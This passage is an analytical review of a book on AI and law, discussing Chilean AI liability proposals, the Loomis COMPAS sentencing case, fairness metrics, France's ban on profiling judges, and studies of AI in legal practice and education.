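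Chile has no general statute on defective products. Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues think that article 2329 of the Civil Code can partly fill the gap. They follow the Chilean jurist Enrique Barros, who holds that once a victim proves the harm and the defect, a court may presume that the defect caused the harm and that the manufacturer was at fault.

The Chilean AI bill, Boletín 16821-19, would add less than one might expect. It was still in its first constitutional stage in June 2026, according to Balmaceda Hoyos. Under article 28 as introduced, someone harmed by the use of an AI system can sue its "operator" for compensation, an end to the harmful conduct, measures to stop it continuing, and publication of the judgment. "Operator" covers the provider, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. Article 29 provides a faster court procedure for these claims. The government's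 message accompanying the bill describes the liability as fault-based.

Diez Ringele argues that this long list does victims more harm than good. Bruno would know that some operator might be liable, but he would still have to prove which one had been careless, and the bill contains no presumptions to help him. The bill also doesn't make operators jointly liable. The Civil Code has a rule on joint liability, but Bruno could use it only after proving that several operators had committed the wrong together. In Diez Ringele's view, the drafters took their broad class of defendants from European texts on strict liability and attached it to a fault-based rule. The criticism of the missing presumptions is convincing. The list itself does little harm, since Bruno would face the same problem of proof without it.

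Diez Ringele's own solution also uses article 2329, which he reads as presuming fault in dangerous activities. He notes that the bill defines high-risk AI by the likelihood and severity of harm, the same features that make an activity dangerous. Someone harmed by a high-risk system could then sue any operator, who would have to disprove both fault and causation. This is simpler than treating robots as animals and needs no new legislation. But an ordinary household robot may not count as high-risk. Diez Ringele also acknowledges a rival view that article 2329 presumes only causation.

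Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern find other gaps. The bill protects only natural persons, so a company whose reputation suffers from false AI-generated statements would have to sue under the general law. It also has no rule on how an operator who has paid can recover from others who share the blame. This makes Amunátegui's use of article 47 more relevant, but the article is poorly suited to the bill. The bill's definition of a deployer excludes private use, an exception that Diez Ringele omits when he quotes it, so Ana is not an operator. Most operators will be businesses, not consumers. Ana would need article 47 only if the Civil Code's ordinary rules made her pay.

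In his column, Amunátegui asks how to judge the acts of something that cannot be at fault. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island comes closest to an answer. As Torres Mac-Pherson and colleagues describe it, the bill would make the developer strictly liable unless the developer could show that the system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If a household robot broke a vase, a court would ask whether a careful housekeeper would have broken it, and could answer without knowing anything about the robot's code. The test works less well where no human does a comparable job, as with a program that makes thousands of trades a second.

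## What does the book say about courts and lawyers?

Someone whose vase a robot has broken mainly wants money, but someone whom a judge may send to prison partly because of a computer's score needs a chance to contest the score first. Lawyers call this protection due process, which means that people facing a serious decision by the state must be able to learn the grounds for it and answer them. In his second chapter, Amunátegui discusses due process alongside other public values, such as proportionality, which means that the state should restrict rights no more than its purpose requires. According to Balmaceda Hoyos, Amunátegui sees possible conflicts between automated decisions and fair procedure, and concludes that a human must oversee such decisions. Amunátegui's main example is a case from Wisconsin.

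### The Loomis case

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff choose treatment and supervision. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS takes information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, compares it with data on similar people, and gives scores from one to ten for the risks of offending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

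The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when refusing probation. The two consecutive sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula as a trade secret, that the score described a group when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the program improperly took his sex into account.

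The state's Supreme Court rejected all of Loomis's arguments. It held that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as his number of arrests (twelve), and could argue that the scores were wrong. It also noted that the judge had considered other information specific to him. On sex, it reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a program that ignored sex would misjudge both groups. The vote was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017 (Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

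The answer on secrecy is the least convincing. Loomis could have corrected the form if it had listed twelve arrests instead of two, but he had no way to find out whether the formula gave arrests far too much weight. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know which state's population the program had compared him with. The studies the Supreme Court cited also disagreed. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 report found that the general score met the usual standard and the violence score did not. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study.

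The court did attach conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider them when asking whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but the scores can't settle the matter, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

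- the formula is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to enforce. For many defendants, "can he be supervised safely?" and "should he go to prison?" are nearly the same question, yet a judge may use the score to answer only the first. The sentencing judge said afterwards that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court concluded that they had carried "little or no weight". This may be true, but nobody can check it, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a North Carolina law journal, argues that the court failed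 to protect Loomis's right to due process.

The case also shows that asking for human oversight isn't enough, since a human judge made every decision. The judge needs the information and the willingness to disagree with the program. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases. Courts could record how often judges disagree with them, and a rate close to zero would suggest that the oversight was a formality.

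### Two measures of fairness

Amunátegui contrasts *Loomis* with the "Machine Learning Fairness" programmes at Amazon and Google, but Balmaceda Hoyos complains that he describes them more than he criticises them.

The complaint matters because fairness can be defined in incompatible ways. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to overestimate the risk of black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed this. The invented figures below show how both sides in such a dispute can calculate correctly.

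| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 36 (60% of 60) | 12 (60% of 20) |
| Rated low-risk | 40 | 80 |
| Rated low-risk and reoffend | 8 (20% of 40) | 16 (20% of 80) |
| Do not reoffend | 56 | 72 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high-risk | 24 (43% of 56) | 8 (11% of 72) |

A high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, so the company can call its program fair. But people in Group A who will not reoffend are almost four times as likely as those in Group B to get a high rating. Better intentions won't remove this difference, because as long as each rating means the same in both groups and the predictions are imperfect, the group with more reoffenders will have more false alarms.

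Somebody therefore has to choose which measure matters more. Google has promised to avoid "unfair bias" but hasn't said which measure it would choose. For a program that affects prison sentences, legislators or courts should make that choice, so Balmaceda Hoyos is right to want more criticism here.

### Registries and online disputes

In the third chapter, Amunátegui discusses the work that programs can take over. He follows the automation of notarial and registry work as it spreads from common-law countries to civil-law ones. Notaries matter more to his readers than to English or American lawyers, because in civil-law countries a notary is usually a trained lawyer with a public office, who checks the parties' identity and consent and keeps the official deed.

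If Ana sells her flat, a program can search the registry for mortgages, fill in the deed and record the new owner. It is harder to automate the conversation in which a notary realizes that she doesn't understand the sale, or that a relative is pushing her into it. A country that automates the whole procedure could easily lose this protection without noticing, because the deeds would look the same.

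Amunátegui gives special attention to online dispute resolution, which both shopping platforms and commercial chambers use. For example, a buyer complains that a parcel never came, the platform checks the delivery record, and the buyer gets a refund or a refusal without seeing a lawyer. Amunátegui accepts that this can be efficient without being unfair. But he warns against treating efficiency as proof of justice, and insists on a transparent procedure and a right of appeal.

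The warning is sound. A platform could settle nearly every dispute within a day and still refund the wrong people. This would be visible in how often appeals change the result, but not in the platform's speed figures. Nobody goes to court over a parcel worth 20 euros, so the appeal has to be cheap and go to a person who can reverse the decision. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale mentions France's optional certification scheme for such platforms among its safeguards, but an optional scheme is unlikely to reach the platforms that most need checking.

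### Predicting what judges will do

Amunátegui traces legal prediction from statistical models of the 1970s to products sold by Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and his own publisher. He cites France as a country that has restricted it. Balmaceda Hoyos describes the French law of March 2019 as a ban on using judges' identities to predict their behaviour "in criminal matters", which in effect leaves prediction to private law.

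This is wrong, because the law put the ban into the codes that govern both the administrative courts and the ordinary courts, which hear civil as well as criminal cases. The Constitutional Council's decision confirming this appears in the Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2020), a dossier for a civil-service exam. The Penal Code articles that Balmaceda Hoyos cites may explain the mistake, but they only supply the penalties. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 1425* (2018), which introduced the ban, lists these as up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros.

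The ban forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. A company may still predict outcomes, for example by using thousands of judgments to estimate what a dismissed worker will receive, but it may not tell the worker that one named judge awards more than another. The Constitutional Council accepted that legislators wanted to prevent pressure on judges and attempts to choose a favourable court.

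The ban probably has little effect on prediction. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, pommedeterresautee, a developer of legal-analytics software, writes that judges' names did not improve the model. In a 2019 essay included in the exam dossier, Jacques-Henri Stahl writes that French judges often decide in panels and deliberate in secret, so a judge's name reveals little about who decided what.

The harm to public scrutiny is greater. The ban makes no exception for researchers or journalists. The amendment's sponsors said they wanted to stop people claiming, for example, that a judge sided more often with women than with men, but someone testing a judge for bias would make the same comparison. Under the ban, a French defendant cannot commission statistics on the judge, much as Loomis could not examine the formula behind his score.

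France may go further. In 2025 a working group recommended removing judges' names from the decisions that courts publish online, partly because of threats and insults on social media. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) would also keep the ban and let professional users obtain fuller versions under licence.

### The forecast about lawyers

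Amunátegui expects AI to take over much of the drafting and reviewing of contracts, while people continue to frame the legal problem and judge the program's output. For example, when a client says her business partner has cheated her, the lawyer works out before any research whether this is a breach of contract, a shareholder dispute or a crime, and which facts would prove it.

Balmaceda Hoyos compares Amunátegui's forecast with the work of Richard Susskind, who argues that lawyers must rethink how they deliver their services. Amunátegui and Susskind both expect machines to take over routine work. But Susskind starts from what clients want, which is usually to have a problem solved rather than to hire a lawyer, and he has long argued that a machine can do a lawyer's work without reasoning like one. Amunátegui's forecast depends much more on machines lacking certain abilities, so progress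 in AI threatens it more directly.

His view was common at the time. Stahl's essay placed judges and lawyers among the professions least exposed to competition from AI, along with dentists, psychoanalysts, priests and writers.

Separating three questions helps test the forecast: Can models frame problems and judge answers? Do they do so reliably? Even if they do, should the law require a responsible person?

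### What models can do

Early tests seemed to support Amunátegui. In February 2023, Navarro-Dolmestch and Fuentes-Loureiro put nine dilemmas to ChatGPT ten times each for *Una aproximación a ChatGPT como herramienta jurídica* (2023). The dilemmas ranged from lying about one's weight on a dating profile to shooting down a hijacked aircraft. The answers contained few legal arguments, and the researchers concluded that ChatGPT was still far from usable in legal practice. The test was weak because the prompts were general yes-or-no questions that didn't ask for legal analysis.

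Later tests used real legal tasks. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly gave some law students access to GPT-4 and graded everyone's work without knowing who had used the model. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

Newer tools improved quality more clearly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared students working without AI, using OpenAI's o1-preview, and using Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering. The experiment involved 127 students and six assignments, and both tools substantially improved the work on four of them (LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025)). Productivity, or output in a given time, rose on five of the six, with statistically significant gains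 of 50% to 130%.

Researchers at Stanford compared AI with 16 law professors on 40 contract law questions. Leodex's *Stanford Study* reports that the AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Reviewers flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with stronger models, so the result probably understates what AI can do now.

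None of these experiments tested framing properly, because the researchers had already written the questions. They show that AI can do much of the work between framing a problem and approving the answer, as Amunátegui expected. But models that produce better legal analysis than professors, and new approaches to famous mathematical problems, can probably also suggest several ways to frame a client's complaint. Getting the facts may be harder, because clients leave things out and some of what a lawyer needs is in a drawer or a witness's memory.

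### Whether they do it reliably

AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) describes the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material. Students using Vincent AI produced about as much invented material as those working without AI. Looking up sources, as Vincent AI does, therefore seems to help, though both tools date from 2024.

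In *¿La era de la desconfianza?*, the Chilean lawyer Jaime Carey (2026) lists cases from New York, Missouri, British Columbia and the Canary Islands in which people's court filings cited judgments that AI models had invented. In February 2026, a civil court in Concepción, Chile, sanctioned a professional for the same thing. These cases don't show how often models invent citations, because nobody counts the filings without mistakes.

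They also complicate the forecast, because the programs made up the judgments but the people who were supposed to judge the output failed to do so. Checking that a judgment exists is relatively easy to automate, since a program can look it up in a database. Checking that it supports the argument takes more skill, and a tired lawyer with a deadline may do it worse than a second program would.

### Why a person might still have to sign

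Requiring a human signature would make sense even if a model were perfectly reliable. A court can fine or suspend a lawyer who files false citations, and that threat gives the lawyer a reason to check them. A judge who signs a sentence has to give reasons, which the defendant can challenge on appeal. Neither argument depends on people thinking better than machines. Amunátegui's chapter on due process contains the material for both arguments, and they justify keeping people in charge better than his claim about what machines can't do.

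However, the requirement can hurt people who can't afford a lawyer, because their alternative to AI is often no help at all. Carey mentions a lawsuit in Illinois that accuses OpenAI of helping someone practise law without authorisation, after that person used its system to write and file court documents without a lawyer. It seems reasonable to require a responsible professional when someone represents others or decides their cases, but much less reasonable to stop people from using AI in their own cases.

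### Teaching future lawyers

Amunátegui's forecast leads him to propose a curriculum with more analysis and ethics and less memorised doctrine. But students who use AI may not learn to analyse anything.

Four professors at the University of Minnesota tested this in a trial published in April 2026. A consultant who had commented on a draft describes the design in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* About 100 students wrote a memo summarising an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, and only half could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone then worked without AI, answering six questions about the rule and writing a second memo that applied it to new facts. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

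The students who had used AI wrote better first memos in less time. The professors had predicted that these students would understand the rule less well, but they did no worse on the questions and better on the new facts. Schwarcz, one of the four, told Law360 that AI had helped the students grasp the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). In many cases, the last-minute revision made the memo slightly worse. TaxProf Blog reports that AI tended to improve weak drafts and worsen the best ones. Part of that pattern may be chance, since a draft that got a lucky high mark tends to score lower the next time.

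The trial supports Amunátegui's emphasis on analysis, but it lasted only a few hours, and the professors warn that lawyers' skills may fade with long use of AI. The trial gives less support for cutting back on doctrine. The professors advise lawyers to use AI mainly in areas they know well enough to check. A lawyer who has never learned the rules of an area is unlikely to notice when a well-written memo leaves out an exception.
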